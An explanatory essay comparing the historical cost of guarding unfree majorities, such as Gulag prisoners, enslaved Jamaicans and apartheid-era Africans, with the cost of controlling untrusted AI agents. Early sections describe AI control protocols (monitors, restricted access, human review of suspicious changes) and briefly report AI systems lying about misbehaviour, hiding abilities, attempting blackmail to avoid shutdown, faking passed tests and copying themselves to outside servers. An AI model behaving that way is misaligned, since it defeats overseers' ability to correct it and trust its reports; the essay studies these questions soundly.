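# What the historical cost of guarding unfree majorities suggests about controlling untrusted AI labor

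## What does it mean to compare AI control with guarding an unfree majority?

A company that hands most of its work to AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, has to decide how far to trust them. If it does not trust them, it must pay for people to review their work, software to flag suspicious actions, and the delay while finished work waits for approval. How much does this oversight cost, and how does paying for it affect the company?

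Masters and states faced a similar question about human beings for more than two thousand years. Spartan citizens lived off the helots, a subject people who farmed their land. Caribbean sugar planters lived off enslaved Africans who outnumbered them many times over, and Russian nobles lived off serfs. All of them spent something to keep these people at work, and all risked revolt. The experience of these small groups, who depended on many people they had reason to fear, includes kinds of cost that a first budget for AI oversight could easily leave out, though it does not forecast what AI will cost.

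The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the comparison explicitly in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*. They argue that companies will by default own advanced AI systems and everything they produce, and that the systems will have no legal right to refuse work. They therefore class such an economy with slavery, serfdom and indenture, which had a poor record on growth, and propose giving AIs a set of legal rights. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, starts instead from the case of an employee who betrays a firm from inside.

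People who control AI systems may be in a similar position to those who guarded unfree workers, in that they depend on work from others whose aims may differ from their own and cannot see everything those others do. Comparing methods of guarding does not liken enslaved people to machines or settle whether AI systems have moral status, meaning whether their interests count for their own sake. The people whom planters and camp commandants held were human beings, and their captivity would have been just as wrong had it cost nothing to enforce.

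### Unfree labor and guard labor

Unfree labor is work by people who may not legally refuse it or leave. Slavery, serfdom, helotage and prison camps all involve it, though daily life in them differed greatly. A Russian serf usually farmed a plot for his own household, while an enslaved worker on a sugar estate cut cane in a gang under a driver. In each case the worker could not bargain by threatening to leave, and somebody had to make sure he stayed.

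*Guard Labor*, by the economists Bowles and Jayadev (2004), uses that term for work spent watching, disciplining or defending against other people rather than producing goods. Enforcement cost is broader and covers everything spent to keep unfree workers at work and obedient, including recapture, punishment and courts.

Bowles and Jayadev wrote about modern capitalist economies and found that guard labor was a significant and growing part of the United States workforce. Watching free workers therefore costs money too, so the cost of keeping workers unfree is only the additional spending on guarding them. Similarly, the cost of controlling AI agents should be measured against what firms already spend checking the work of their human staff.

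Guard labor is also hard to count because the same person often guards and manages. A plantation driver set the work gang's pace and kept its members from escaping. A software engineer who reviews an AI agent's code for honest mistakes might also find deliberate sabotage. Most current figures on AI oversight combine guarding and managing, so only part of the labor they measure is due to distrust.

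### Control and alignment

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers or users do not want. In their Windfall Trust post, Salib and Goldstein define the term broadly to include any system that sometimes pursues goals or carries out strategies people do not want. By that standard, they count every leading system as misaligned to some degree, and they point to systems that have acted badly and then lied about it, hidden their abilities, or tried blackmail to avoid shutdown. The standard covers everything from nuisances, such as an agent reporting a failed test as passed, to behavior that could be disastrous, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server.

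Developers have two broad responses, alignment and AI control. Alignment is the attempt to shape what a system wants, mostly through training, so that it would not do serious harm even if it had the chance. AI control is the attempt to prevent serious harm from a system that may want to cause it, by limiting what the system can do. For example, developers working on alignment for an agent that writes a bank's code try to give it no inclination to plant a hidden way into the bank's systems. Developers working on control assume the agent may have that inclination, so they restrict the files it can touch, have a separate monitor examine each change, and hold back suspicious changes until a person has looked at them.

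The two also call for different tests. According to Redwood Research's *AI Control*, an AI is controlled if it is unable to cause damage even when it is egregiously misaligned. Researchers can check this by measuring whether the model can defeat the safeguards, without having to find out whether it would try. This helps because a capable model may recognize a test and behave well during it. In its first paper on AI control, Redwood Research studied a technique that uses a weaker, trusted model to oversee a stronger, untrusted one.

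A developer who relies on control pays for safeguards even if the model would never have misbehaved, because "untrusted" means only that nobody has been able to rule out bad intentions. If alignment succeeded and developers could verify that it had, they could drop many of the checks. Until then, control adds expense to every task, and developers have to reassess those safeguards whenever a more capable model arrives that might get past the old monitor. Most developers will use both alignment and control, but the historical comparison bears mainly on control, because guards, passes and patrols were meant to work on people who wanted to leave.

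### In what sense AI workers are a majority

A subordinate majority is an unfree or rightless population that outnumbers those who control it, either in a whole society or in the places where it works. The definition includes workplaces because an overseer's problem depended on the numbers around him. In 1860 enslaved people made up about a third of the population of the American slave states, but more than half in South Carolina and Mississippi, and nearly everyone on a large plantation.

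AI agents are already a majority in this local sense, if one counts hours or output. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company's own employees, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees did. Agents had passed the human total only in March, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In April, Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approve what the AI writes, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

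Most workplaces are not like these leading laboratories. In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals that EconoTimes also cites, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly helped write 42% of their code in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

Projected hardware production could support a much larger majority. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need to estimate how many chips could be made, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They concluded that computing capacity produced over about two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, a little over four full-time jobs, so these agents would supply the hours of 140 million to 700 million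 full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The estimate measures only capacity, and Li and Bye leave open whether there will be enough demand to keep so many agents busy.

Hours and lines of code are loose measures of a workforce, because agents often work much faster than people and the quality of their work varies. Counting agents is even harder. The estimate by Li and Bye treats each continuously running session of a model as one agent, but a thousand sessions may all be copies of the same trained system, which makes them in some ways more like one worker in a thousand places than a thousand workers. So "majority" here means that agents do most of the work in particular workplaces. That is enough to raise the guard's problem, which begins when the people in charge can no longer look at most of what happens.

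### Four kinds of cost

Direct overhead is the money, computing, staff time and delay that go into watching, and it is the easiest cost to see. For AI it is already noticeable, even where nobody suspects sabotage. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and used differences in when the firms adopted AI coding tools to estimate the tools' effects. Agents raised coding productivity, but they also made reviews longer, drew more comments from reviewers and increased the share of changes that needed revision, so part of the gain did not reach the finished software.

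In some jobs, people cannot inspect everything AI agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) highlights the Anthropic study's estimate that marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours just to read a week's output from their own agents, while engineers and researchers would need 424 hours. At 250 words a minute, 424 hours of reading is more than six million words. Reading all of it would require over ten full-time readers for every engineer, and checking it would take much more work.

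Nobody proposes to do this, and much of that text is probably not worth reading. Companies instead automate part of the inspection. Anthropic has a Claude model examine every proposed change to its code, and estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. This saves a lot of human time, and it also means that the guards come from the same population as those they guard, as people have long arranged with human guards.

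Some of the cost of control falls on people who do not share in the profits. In the American South, local governments organized slave patrols whose riders included white men who owned no slaves. A patrol costs roughly the same whether a planter or a county pays for it, so shifting the cost does not by itself increase the total, and an estimate of that total should count each patrol only once. But an owner who pays only part of the cost of control will use more unfree labor than he would if he paid all of it. An AI company would be in a similar position if its agents did damage that customers, other firms or public agencies had to find and repair.

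Fragility is the risk that an arrangement that usually works will fail badly on a rare occasion, and it may not appear in a budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colony spends 2% of its yearly output on guards and faces a 1% chance each year of a revolt that would destroy property worth ten years' output. The expected yearly loss from revolt is then 10% of output, five times what the colony spends on guards. A historian who looked only at the guards' payroll in a quiet decade would conclude that control was cheap. An AI developer with a small monitoring budget and no serious incidents so far could make the same mistake, because a dangerous system can also have a short clean record by luck.

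Guarding can also distort the institutions of the people who do it. Several American states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and Spartan citizens organized much of their lives around military readiness, in part because of the helots. Such laws and habits may outlast the danger that prompted them, and they also burden free people. The evidence from AI companies is thin and early. Wilmers and colleagues describe employees who turn to building visibility tools and monitoring agents' work, and hiring managers who now put more weight on judgment and autonomy than on technical expertise. They write, as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, that private work in unlogged meetings and messages has become "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". So far these changes look like adaptation to working alongside agents. A company that recorded everything for fear of its agents would push its human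 staff further in the same direction.

### Output lost to unfreedom

These four costs are separate from the output lost because unfree people work less well or in the wrong jobs. The argument in the Windfall Trust post rests mainly on that lost output. Workers who cannot keep what they earn have little reason to exert themselves or invent anything. Their owners assign them to tasks that suit the owners, even where they would be worth more elsewhere, and they are hard to hold legally to contracts or liable for harm. Salib and Goldstein cite a study by Markevich and Zhuravskaya, which found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%. That figure measures the effect of ending the whole institution, not how much the Russian state and nobility had been spending on guards.

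One workable distinction is that the cost of guarding comes from what controllers do to keep control, such as riding patrol or making an agent wait for approval, while lost output comes from what workers leave undone, such as slow hoeing or an idea that nobody mentions. The distinction is less clear when an owner hires a second overseer to speed up the hoeing, because he is spending more on guard labor to lose less output. Low spending on guards is therefore weak evidence that a system of unfree labor was efficient, since the owner may have decided that better work was not worth the price of forcing it.

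## How many people and how much money did guarding take?

The easiest way to compare guarding across different societies is to count the guards per hundred people held. This measure is crude because it leaves out informers, courts and most overseers, and counts a soldier in a distant fort the same as a sentry at a camp gate. But it is easier to use than money because armies and prison services listed their men, while few masters or states worked out how much they spent on keeping people obedient. Soviet labor camps used roughly five to ten guards per hundred prisoners. Jamaica in the last decades of slavery had fewer than one regular soldier per hundred enslaved people, and apartheid South Africa had fewer than one police officer per hundred Africans.

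### Guards and prisoners in the Soviet camps

The Gulag, a Russian acronym for Main Administration of Camps, ran the Soviet Union's labor camps from 1930 to 1959, and its archives allow the most precise count. Gregory gives guard and inmate figures for four years in *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag*. At the start of 1941, 107,000 guards held 1.9 million inmates, or 5.6 guards per hundred inmates. The ratio was 5.3 in 1947, after the war had reduced both groups, then 8.9 in 1951 and 10.2 in 1953. Between 1947 and 1953, the number of guards nearly tripled, while the number of inmates rose by about half.

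Those ratios cover both camps and colonies. Camps had fences and strict supervision, while colonies relied partly on remoteness and internal passport rules to keep people from leaving. If every guard had served in a camp, there would have been about 15 guards per hundred camp prisoners in 1953, so the ratio inside a fenced camp was probably between 10 and 15. It may have been lower before the war. *Making a Career in the GULAG Archipelago*, a study of staff at the White Sea–Baltic camp in northwestern Russia, gives 4,097 armed guards and 70,811 prisoners just before the German invasion, or 5.8 per hundred, which is very close to the national figure.

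Archival counts of Gulag guards differ slightly. *Who Is the Prisoner Here?*, a chapter on the guards, gives 234,000 at Stalin's death in March 1953, while Gregory gives 257,000 for the start of that year. The lower count reduces the ratio to 9.4 guards per hundred prisoners. The same chapter puts the whole Gulag staff at 446,000, or about 18 per hundred prisoners. It also reports that in 1945 the Nazi concentration camps had 55,000 guards for 700,000 inmates, just under 8 per hundred. Those camps existed largely to kill people, so the similar ratio does not mean that their guards did similar work.

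Gulag prisoners made up about 2% of the Soviet labor force of nearly 100 million, and their guards about a quarter of 1%, so guarding took few people for the country as a whole. Prisoners were a majority only where they worked. The Gulag's staffing plan for 1950 assigned them 73% of its jobs. For the camps, guarding was a heavy burden, and heavier than the headcount suggests, because prisoners produced less than free workers. The historian Sokolov puts labor productivity in the Gulag's production branches at 50 to 60% of the civilian level. At that rate, a hundred prisoners did the work of 50 to 60 civilians, so ten guards per hundred prisoners meant 17 to 20 guards for every hundred civilian workers the prisoners replaced.

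### Who the guards were

Few people wanted to guard the camps. In 1945, according to *Who Is the Prisoner Here?*, 90% of the guard division had at most an elementary education and almost 80% had served less than a year. A letter that August to Lavrenty Beria, head of the interior ministry, described most guards as over forty, unfit for military service, disabled by the war, or women. Many camps could not give them uniforms. Officials proposed moving the guards into the ministry's special forces, but the ministry refused, partly because of the expense, and kept a large force of poorly qualified guards.

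Discipline was poor. In 1948 the camps lost 22% of their employees, including almost 20,000 fired for breaches of discipline and similar offenses. More than a fifth of authorized posts were vacant that year. In 1951 an official reported that an escort had got drunk with two prisoners and handed one of them his automatic rifle, and that the prisoner had shot him in the leg. The official added that such cases were not rare.

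To fill the gaps, camp commanders armed prisoners. In January 1939, 25,023 of the 94,921 armed guards were serving sentences. If the same share held in 1941, the camps had about four free guards per hundred inmates. The share could be much higher locally. In May 1931, 57 of the roughly 80 men in one guard platoon at the White Sea–Baltic camp were prisoners. *Making a Career in the GULAG Archipelago* describes how the camp's security section checked applicants' files before accepting them. Most had grown up as poor peasants or workers, and many had served in the army. Their convictions were for ordinary crimes, including fraud and murder, rather than political ones. Prisoners competed for these posts, and some applied to stay on as paid guards after their sentences ended. Using a prisoner as a guard saved the state from hiring one, but it also took a laborer out of production.

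The count of guards also leaves out inmates who informed on other inmates. Camp records listed almost 140,000 of these informers, half of them assigned to report escape plans.

Khlevnyuk explains in *The Scale, Structure and Trends of Development* that camp managers who were short of guards let some prisoners move about outside the camp without an escort, sometimes without Moscow's permission. Sokolov found that 11% of inmates worked unguarded in 1947 and that the share kept growing. Excluding these inmates raises the 1947 ratio from 5.3 to about 6. Logging and construction required prisoners to move between sites, and every move would otherwise have needed an escort. Gregory treats this conflict between getting work done and preventing escapes as a permanent feature of the system. Building workshops beside the barracks eased the conflict, but that was expensive too.

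The Gulag's guard ratio nearly doubled in Stalin's last years, but control did not become firmer. Alexopoulos (2008) describes a camp system that became increasingly unmanageable in that period, with violence and insubordination among both prisoners and camp authorities. The ministry may have hired more guards because order was breaking down, in which case a high guard ratio is a sign of trouble as much as of strength.

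### What the camps spent and earned

National accounts that list guarding separately are hard to find, but one camp's books give an idea of what it cost. Ryabova (2024), in *Economic aspects of the effectiveness of forced labor*, reconstructed the finances of the South Kuzbass camp in Siberia, a logging operation that held more than 24,000 prisoners by 1952. That year the prisoners produced goods worth 117 million rubles. Their upkeep, including food, clothing, medical care and wages, cost 108 million, and running the whole camp cost 160 million.

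Other years were similar. From 1950 to 1956, output was worth between 90% and 114% of the cost of upkeep, and it exceeded that cost in four of the seven years. It never covered more than 73% of the camp's total spending. So the prisoners roughly paid for their own upkeep, and the state paid for most of the apparatus around them. This apparatus took between 28% and 37% of spending and included weapons, dogs, horses, transport, building repairs and services for staff. Some of these were production expenses that any logging company would have had, so guarding at South Kuzbass cost less than about a third of the budget.

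The case for the camps is stronger in gold mining. Khlevnyuk reports in *The Economy of the Gulag* that in 1939 the government set an accounting price of 6.9 rubles for a gram of gold from the interior ministry's mines, while civilian enterprises charged 15.3 to 16.7 rubles. Camp tin cost about a third less than civilian tin. But the mines in the Far East had low prices because they worked the richest deposits first. The gold content of the sands they washed fell from 27 grams per cubic meter in the mid-1930s to about 7 by 1946–47, and output dropped sharply. Camp officials and prisoners also inflated production figures so routinely that they had a slang word for it, *tufta*. Khlevnyuk concludes that forced labor was more a heavy overhead for the Soviet economy than a source of profit.

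His argument covers much more than guarding. He also counts railways that prisoners started and nobody finished, and the White Sea-Baltic Canal, which ran at 44% of capacity in 1940 and 20% in 1950. Planners approved these projects carelessly because the labor seemed free. The waste would have been just as large if the prisoners had needed no guards.

The camps may also have produced a gain that did not appear in their accounts. Miller and Smith (2015), in *In the shadow of the Gulag*, adapt a model in which employers pay more than they need to, so that workers fear losing their jobs and put in effort. They argue that under Stalin, fear of prison could motivate workers as fear of unemployment does elsewhere, which let the state pay lower wages to everyone outside the camps and invest the difference. Sokolov reports that in 1943 and again in 1944 the authorities punished about a million workers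 under a single labor law and imprisoned some 160,000 of them. If Miller and Smith are right, a camp that lost money every year could still have paid for itself from the government's point of view. But the gain came from holding down Soviet workers' wages, so it transferred value to the state without creating any.

### The officials' case for fewer prisoners

While Stalin was still alive, officials in the interior ministry already wanted to shrink the camps. Tikhonov's *The End of the Gulag* traces their plans through the archives. In June 1951 a deputy minister, S. S. Mamulov, proposed turning almost 70% of inmates into exiles, who would live in remote regions under ordinary labor law and work on the ministry's projects for reduced wages. He expected this to save the state budget 8 billion rubles a year and to reduce escapes, because the remaining guards could concentrate on the most dangerous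 prisoners.

The proposal covered about 1.8 million people, so the saving came to roughly 4,500 rubles per person. South Kuzbass spent about that much on the upkeep of each prisoner in 1952. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that most of the money Mamulov hoped to save was going to food, clothing and wages, with a smaller share going to guards.

The head of the Gulag, I. Dolgikh, objected that the plan would disrupt every enterprise that relied on camp labor, require heavy capital spending and release many repeat offenders. The ministry rejected the plan. Stalin died in March 1953, and within three weeks Beria had drafted an amnesty. Over the next three months the state released some 1.5 million people, about 60% of all inmates. Tikhonov compared the two lists by type of crime and found them nearly identical. For example, people convicted of stealing personal property made up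 24% of each.

This is good evidence that officials had a plan ready, but weaker evidence that the new leaders acted on it because of cost. Sokolov attributes the decision partly to Beria's knowledge that camp labor was unproductive and unprofitable. But Khlevnyuk also points to unrest in the camps and to a construction program that had grown out of control. The ministry's projects for 1953 had an estimated cost of 105 billion rubles, and the government had allotted 13 billion. Mamulov himself thought that most of the prisoners were not worth guarding, not that guarding was a mistake in general.

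### Garrisons and quotas in the British Caribbean

When Britain's abolition act took effect in 1834, Jamaica had about 311,000 enslaved people, more than four-fifths of its inhabitants. Over the previous two decades, Britain had kept an average of roughly 2,500 regular soldiers there, or about 0.8 per hundred enslaved people. Free men of military age also owed service in the militia, so planters could call out a considerably larger force in an emergency.

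A garrison was expensive for its size because tropical disease killed more than a tenth of the soldiers in Jamaica in an average year, and the army had to keep shipping out replacements. Britain paid most of the cost, although in the eighteenth century the Jamaican assembly paid the troops a supplement because planters were anxious to keep them. Not all of this spending was a cost of slavery. The same regiments defended the island against France and Spain, and Britain would have stationed some of them in such a valuable colony even if its workers had been free.

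The island assemblies also tried to put white men on the estates. Deficiency laws required a planter to employ white men in proportion to the number of people he enslaved, or pay a fine. A common quota in eighteenth-century Jamaica was one white man for every thirty enslaved people, or 3.3 per hundred. These men were only partly guards, since they worked as overseers, bookkeepers and craftsmen and also served in the militia. Many planters found it cheaper to pay the fine, and the fines became a regular source of public revenue. The assembly presumably made the quota compulsory because the men on each estate also protected its neighbors, so a planter could save money by relying on men his neighbors employed.

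### Pass laws in South Africa

Apartheid South Africa controlled a majority that worked for wages and was not enslaved. The pass laws required Africans to carry a document showing where they were allowed to live and work. Related rules, called influx control, barred those without permission from staying in a city for more than 72 hours. These laws were meant to supply employers with workers while keeping the workers' families and the unemployed in the countryside.

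Enforcing this led to more than 17 million arrests or prosecutions between 1916 and 1984, according to official returns. In the late 1960s there were over half a million a year, or around four for every hundred Africans in the country. Each case took up the time of police, clerks and magistrates, and often required a cell. The person arrested lost days of work and sometimes the job.

Yet the police force was small. In the mid-1980s it had roughly 45,000 members, about half of them Black, for some 24 million Africans, or around 0.2 per hundred. That figure leaves out the army, the township authorities and the employers who had to check passes, but it includes police who worked on burglaries and traffic.

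Parliament repealed influx control in 1986, after millions of people had moved to the cities in defiance of it. The government stopped trying to check every African's right to be in a particular place, but it kept policing the majority. It had declared a nationwide state of emergency a few weeks before the repeal took effect, and it went on recruiting police.

### The ratios side by side

The figures for Jamaica and South Africa are rounded and show only an order of magnitude.

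| Place | Date | Size of the controlled population | Guards per 100 | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet camps and colonies | 1941 | About 2% of the national labor force | 5.6 | Good: archive count from Gregory, but some guards were prisoners |
| Soviet camps and colonies | 1947 | About 2% | 5.3 | Good, with the same caution; 11% of inmates worked unguarded |
| Soviet camps and colonies | 1951 | About 2% | 8.9 | Good, with the same caution |
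| Soviet camps and colonies | 1953 | About 2% | 9.4 to 10.2 | Good, though two counts differ |
| White Sea–Baltic camp | About 1941 | 87% of the camp's workforce | 5.8 | Fair: a single camp |
| Nazi concentration camps | 1945 | 700,000 inmates | 7.9 | Fair: rounded totals |
| Jamaica, regular troops | 1817–1836 | Over four-fifths of the island | About 0.8 | Rough: omits militia and estate staff |
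| Jamaica, estate quota | 18th century | Nearly everyone on an estate | 3.3 | A legal target that many planters missed |
| South Africa, police | Mid-1980s | About three-quarters of the country | About 0.2 | Rough: includes ordinary policing |

The camps had far more guards per hundred unfree people than the whole societies did, partly because the counts include different things. Camp guards watched prisoners all day, whereas in Jamaica drivers and overseers did the daily watching while soldiers waited in barracks for trouble. If every Jamaican estate had met its quota, the soldiers and white staff together would have come to about 4 per hundred, not far below the Soviet figure for 1947. A settled population with families and garden plots also needs fewer guards than a camp full of recent captives.

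Two well-known cases, Sparta and the American South, are missing because nobody can put a comparable number on them. In Sparta the citizen army was the guard, so there was no separate force to count. In the American South, where the enslaved were a minority in most states, slave patrols consisted of part-time riders, and the time this took from their own farms was rarely recorded. Such records understate guarding most where ordinary people did it as a duty, and are better where a state paid its guards.

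### Guard labor in free economies

We need to know how much guard labor free economies use to judge how much of the Soviet or Jamaican figure was due to unfreedom. Bowles and Jayadev estimated this for the United States by counting people who worked as police, private security guards, soldiers and workplace supervisors. In a passage that Econlib (2007) quotes, they put guard labor at roughly one in four members of the labor force, four times the share in 1890, which implies about 6% in that year. Modern Sweden's share was less than half the modern American share, which implies no more than about 12%.

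On the scale used for the camps, one in four is 33 guards for every hundred other workers, more than three times the Gulag's ratio in 1953. The number is so high because most of the people counted as guards are supervisors. Common Dreams' *Labor's Leadership Lost* (2010), drawing on the economist Michael Perelman, puts supervisors at less than 1% of the American labor force in 1890 and nearly 16% in 2010. Subtracting these shares from Bowles and Jayadev's totals suggests that all other guard labor less than doubled, from about 5% of the labor force in 1890 to 9% in recent years. These figures are rough because the years do not match exactly, but supervisors seem to account for about four-fifths of the long rise in guard labor.

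But supervisors, like plantation drivers, manage as well as guard. If they spend half their time planning shifts, training new staff and doing other ordinary management, the American share falls from 25% to about 17%. The 25% estimate is therefore best read as an upper limit. Differences between countries may also partly reflect how readily employers call workers supervisors.

Another objection is that drug prohibition explains the pattern, because outlawing drugs creates a black market, and the country then needs police, prison staff and private guards to deal with the resulting crime. This may explain some of the difference between the United States and Sweden. It cannot explain much of the growth since 1890, because banning drugs does not lead businesses such as insurance companies to hire more supervisors.

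*The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States* (Petach and Wilson, 2024) defines guard labor as occupations devoted to getting work out of others. By that definition, it grew from 19.5% of the labor force in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017. The paper also compares commuting zones, the areas within which people live and travel to work, and finds that guard labor was more common in zones with greater income inequality, weaker unions and more racial animosity. These are correlations, and causation could run in either direction for any of them. For instance, an unequal city may need more guards, or employers who rely on close supervision may hold wages down and make the city more unequal.

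Petach and Wilson also found that when supervisors' share of local employment rose, everyone else's wages fell. Economists who see supervision as discipline would predict this. An employer can discourage slacking by paying so well that workers dread being fired, or by watching closely enough to catch slackers, so an employer who watches more can pay less. If supervisors mainly made their staff more productive, wages should have risen as supervisors' share grew, or at least not fallen. However, industries with low-paid, inexperienced workers might need more supervisors, and occupational data cannot show what those supervisors did.

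For the camps, this means that the right comparison is with the armed guards alone. In 1953 the Gulag had 9 or 10 armed guards per hundred prisoners, and their jobs had almost no civilian counterpart. Most of the other 8 employees per hundred prisoners did work that a free logging company in Siberia would also have needed, as foremen, clerks and managers.

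## What kinds of work can be forced, and what does checking it cost?

The number of guards an owner hires depends on what he gains from each additional one. At a logging camp, the commander could count the felled trees at the end of the day. A merchant who left an enslaved clerk in charge of his accounts had no such simple way to check the work, and more guards would not have given him one. Economists who study unfree labor therefore start from the cost of finding out what a worker has done, and ask what an owner would do if that cost were zero.

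### If watching were free

*An Economic Analysis of Slavery* (Barzel, 1977) considers an owner who can watch and command workers at no cost. A free worker stops when another hour's pay is worth less to him than an hour of rest. The owner gains nothing from a worker's rest, so he would raise the hours and the pace until fatigue meant that more work produced only enough to cover the extra food it required. The worker would produce more than an equally able free person, eat more because hard labor uses more energy, and keep only what he needed to go on working.

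In that imaginary world, buying his freedom would be pointless for a worker. The owner would set the price at everything the worker could produce beyond his upkeep for the rest of his life, and the freed worker would have to work exactly as hard as before to repay a loan of that size.

Real owners had to pay for supervision, and each additional overseer caught less shirking than the one before, so owners tolerated some idleness. A small payment to the enslaved workers might also get more work out of them than another overseer would, and Barzel counts such payments as a form of policing. Slavery could last only where the extra work an owner forced out of people was worth more than the cost of supervising them plus the loss from the shirking that remained. The evidence that slave plantations were productive, which the next section examines, therefore comes from activities where slavery was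 profitable, and it does not tell us how slavery would have done elsewhere.

The theory leaves out cruelty, status and affection because it assumes owners care only about wealth. Barzel also admits that some of his historical examples are ones he found to fit the hypothesis, so they are better as illustrations than as tests.

### Watching the worker or measuring the work

An owner can watch effort or measure the result afterward. Someone has to be there all day to watch effort. The journalist Frederick Law Olmsted, who toured the slave states in the 1850s, saw an overseer ride up and down a line of field hands who stopped work at whichever end he had just left. Measuring results takes much less time, but the result must be measurable, and the owner has to check its quality as well as its quantity.

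Some planters used the task system, in which each worker had a daily quota, such as a marked area of a field, and could stop after finishing it. Olmsted reported that the quickest workers were often done by two in the afternoon. On one estate he watched women burn weed seeds off the ground, a job they usually did by task. Rain had made some patches harder than others, so the planter had put the women on day work under a driver. The planter found the ground well burned, but thought they had covered no more than a quarter of the usual area. His figure was a guess, and the wet ground must explain part of the shortfall, but the women had also lost any reason to hurry.

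If an owner set each worker's quota by how strong they seemed, everyone would have a reason to look weak. Planters instead sorted people into broad classes, from quarter-hands to full hands, and gave everyone in a class the same customary task. This saved on supervision, but the owner lost the afternoon work of strong people who finished early, and the weakest could ruin their health trying to keep up. Barzel argues that even an owner who cared only about money might let some people work themselves to death, since excusing one person would encourage others to feign weakness.

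Owners also watched what people consumed. They handed out food, clothing and medicine rather than cash, partly to keep workers from buying whiskey. The manager of one estate was willing to spend money on enforcing this, and had a standing offer to buy out the white liquor sellers nearby for much more than their land was worth.

### Effort and care

Work that an owner can easily measure tends to be mostly physical. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, builds a theory on this, distinguishing effort-intensive work, which depends on visible exertion, from care-intensive work, which depends on attention and judgment that are hard to observe. Every job needs some of both, in varying proportions.

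He argues that threats suit work that takes effort, while rewards suit work that takes care. Fear and anger help a worker dig or haul but make it harder for him to think. Threats also make workers resentful, and a resentful worker in a delicate job can do a great deal of damage that nobody can trace to him. An overseer can see at once that a man is carrying ore too slowly, but may not discover that a vine was badly pruned until the next harvest, when the weather could explain the poor crop equally well.

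Mining shows the pattern within a single industry. At Potosí, the great silver mine of Spanish South America, forced workers in the late colonial period carried and ground ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free. In the Chocó region of Colombia, enslaved gold miners won their freedom unusually often. This fits the pattern, because they worked loose gravel rather than hard rock, and separating gold from gravel takes care and offers many chances to steal some. Even galley rowing required skill when the oars were arranged most efficiently, which was one reason some fleets preferred free crews.

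On farms, the difference lay in how much a careless worker could ruin. Fenoaltea estimates that the tools, animals, buildings and other vulnerable property on farms in the American South came to about $200 per enslaved person in 1860, a quarter of the average price of a slave. In Roman Italy, planting and preparing a vineyard cost about 2,000 sesterces per iugerum (roughly a quarter of a hectare). A slave cost about as much and tended about five iugera, so each worker tended vines and improvements worth about five times his own price. A cotton planter could drive his workers hard and replace the hoes they broke, but a vineyard owner who drove his workers as hard risked losing vines that had taken years to mature.

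In crafts, households and trade, owners relied more on rewards. Roman masters put slaves in charge of shops, cargoes and loans, and often let them manage a fund called a *peculium* almost as if it were their own. A master needed a slave buying grain in a distant port to want the deal to go well, because the master would hear only the slave's account of it.

### Freedom as a reward

The largest reward an owner could offer a slave was manumission, or legal release. Temin (2001) argues in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* that Roman masters freed people often enough to give slaves a reason to cooperate. Barzel cites Athenian records from 349 to 329 BC that list the occupations of 79 freed men and 56 freed women. Only 12 of the men and none of the women had worked in agriculture.

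*Slavery and Information* (Dari-Mattiacci, 2013) attributes this pattern to slaves in some occupations knowing much more than their masters about the work and how well it could be done. A master cannot punish a slave for failing to use skill he does not know about, so he has to make it worthwhile for the slave to reveal it. Consistent with this prediction, Dari-Mattiacci finds that slaves in such occupations had a better chance of being freed, both in Rome and in the Atlantic world.

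Fenoaltea makes a similar argument but thinks threats fail because fear spoils careful work, whereas Dari-Mattiacci thinks they fail because the master cannot tell good work from bad. The two explanations would differ on a job that takes great care but leaves obvious flaws when it goes wrong, such as fine weaving. Threats should work there if Dari-Mattiacci is right, because the master can see every mistake, but fail if Fenoaltea is right. Most skilled jobs are both delicate and hard to judge, so it is hard to tell from records of who was freed which explanation is right.

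The pattern also has simpler explanations. Domestic servants and craftsmen in the West Indies spent more time with their masters than field workers did, and had more chances to earn cash. Some masters freed people out of affection, or because those people were their own children. All of this would produce more manumission in towns and households even if no owner had thought about incentives.

Self-purchase gives better evidence on cost, because the owner named a price. Olmsted heard of an enslaved man who should have earned the estate that held him $150 a year. In one year he brought in $18 and cost $45 in medical bills. The executor, having tried everything else, offered him his freedom for a sum that Olmsted remembered as $400. The man took extra work in a tobacco factory, got some help from a free brother and soon paid it off. He had been able to earn the money all along, but the estate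 had found no way to make him do it. Barzel notes that some skilled workers bought themselves within ten years. If policing them had cost nothing, it should have taken a lifetime, so their owners must have been getting far less than the full value of their labor.

The same story shows why many owners refused to sell enslaved people their freedom. If one man could lower his price by falling ill and working badly, others would notice. An archdeacon in Barbados gave this as a reason for resisting self-purchase, and an owner could protect himself by announcing that he would never sell anyone their freedom. Neighbors objected too, because a runaway could pass as free where many free Black people lived, so each sale made everyone else's workers harder to hold. A sale might benefit both the owner and the enslaved worker while raising the cost of guarding for the rest of the county. Several American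 states restricted manumission, and custom discouraged it.

Self-purchase was almost unknown on plantations. Earlier writers had cited two planters who allowed it, but Fenoaltea traced the references and found that both were the same man, John McDonogh of Louisiana, whose enslaved workers made bricks and built houses. McDonogh had turned down $5,000 for a man who was buying his own freedom from him for $600, which looks more like charity than business.

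### What guns do

Owners could also make it more painful to refuse work. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) uses "guns" as shorthand for anything that does this, including guards, confiscated identity papers, courts that favor owners, and strikebreakers.

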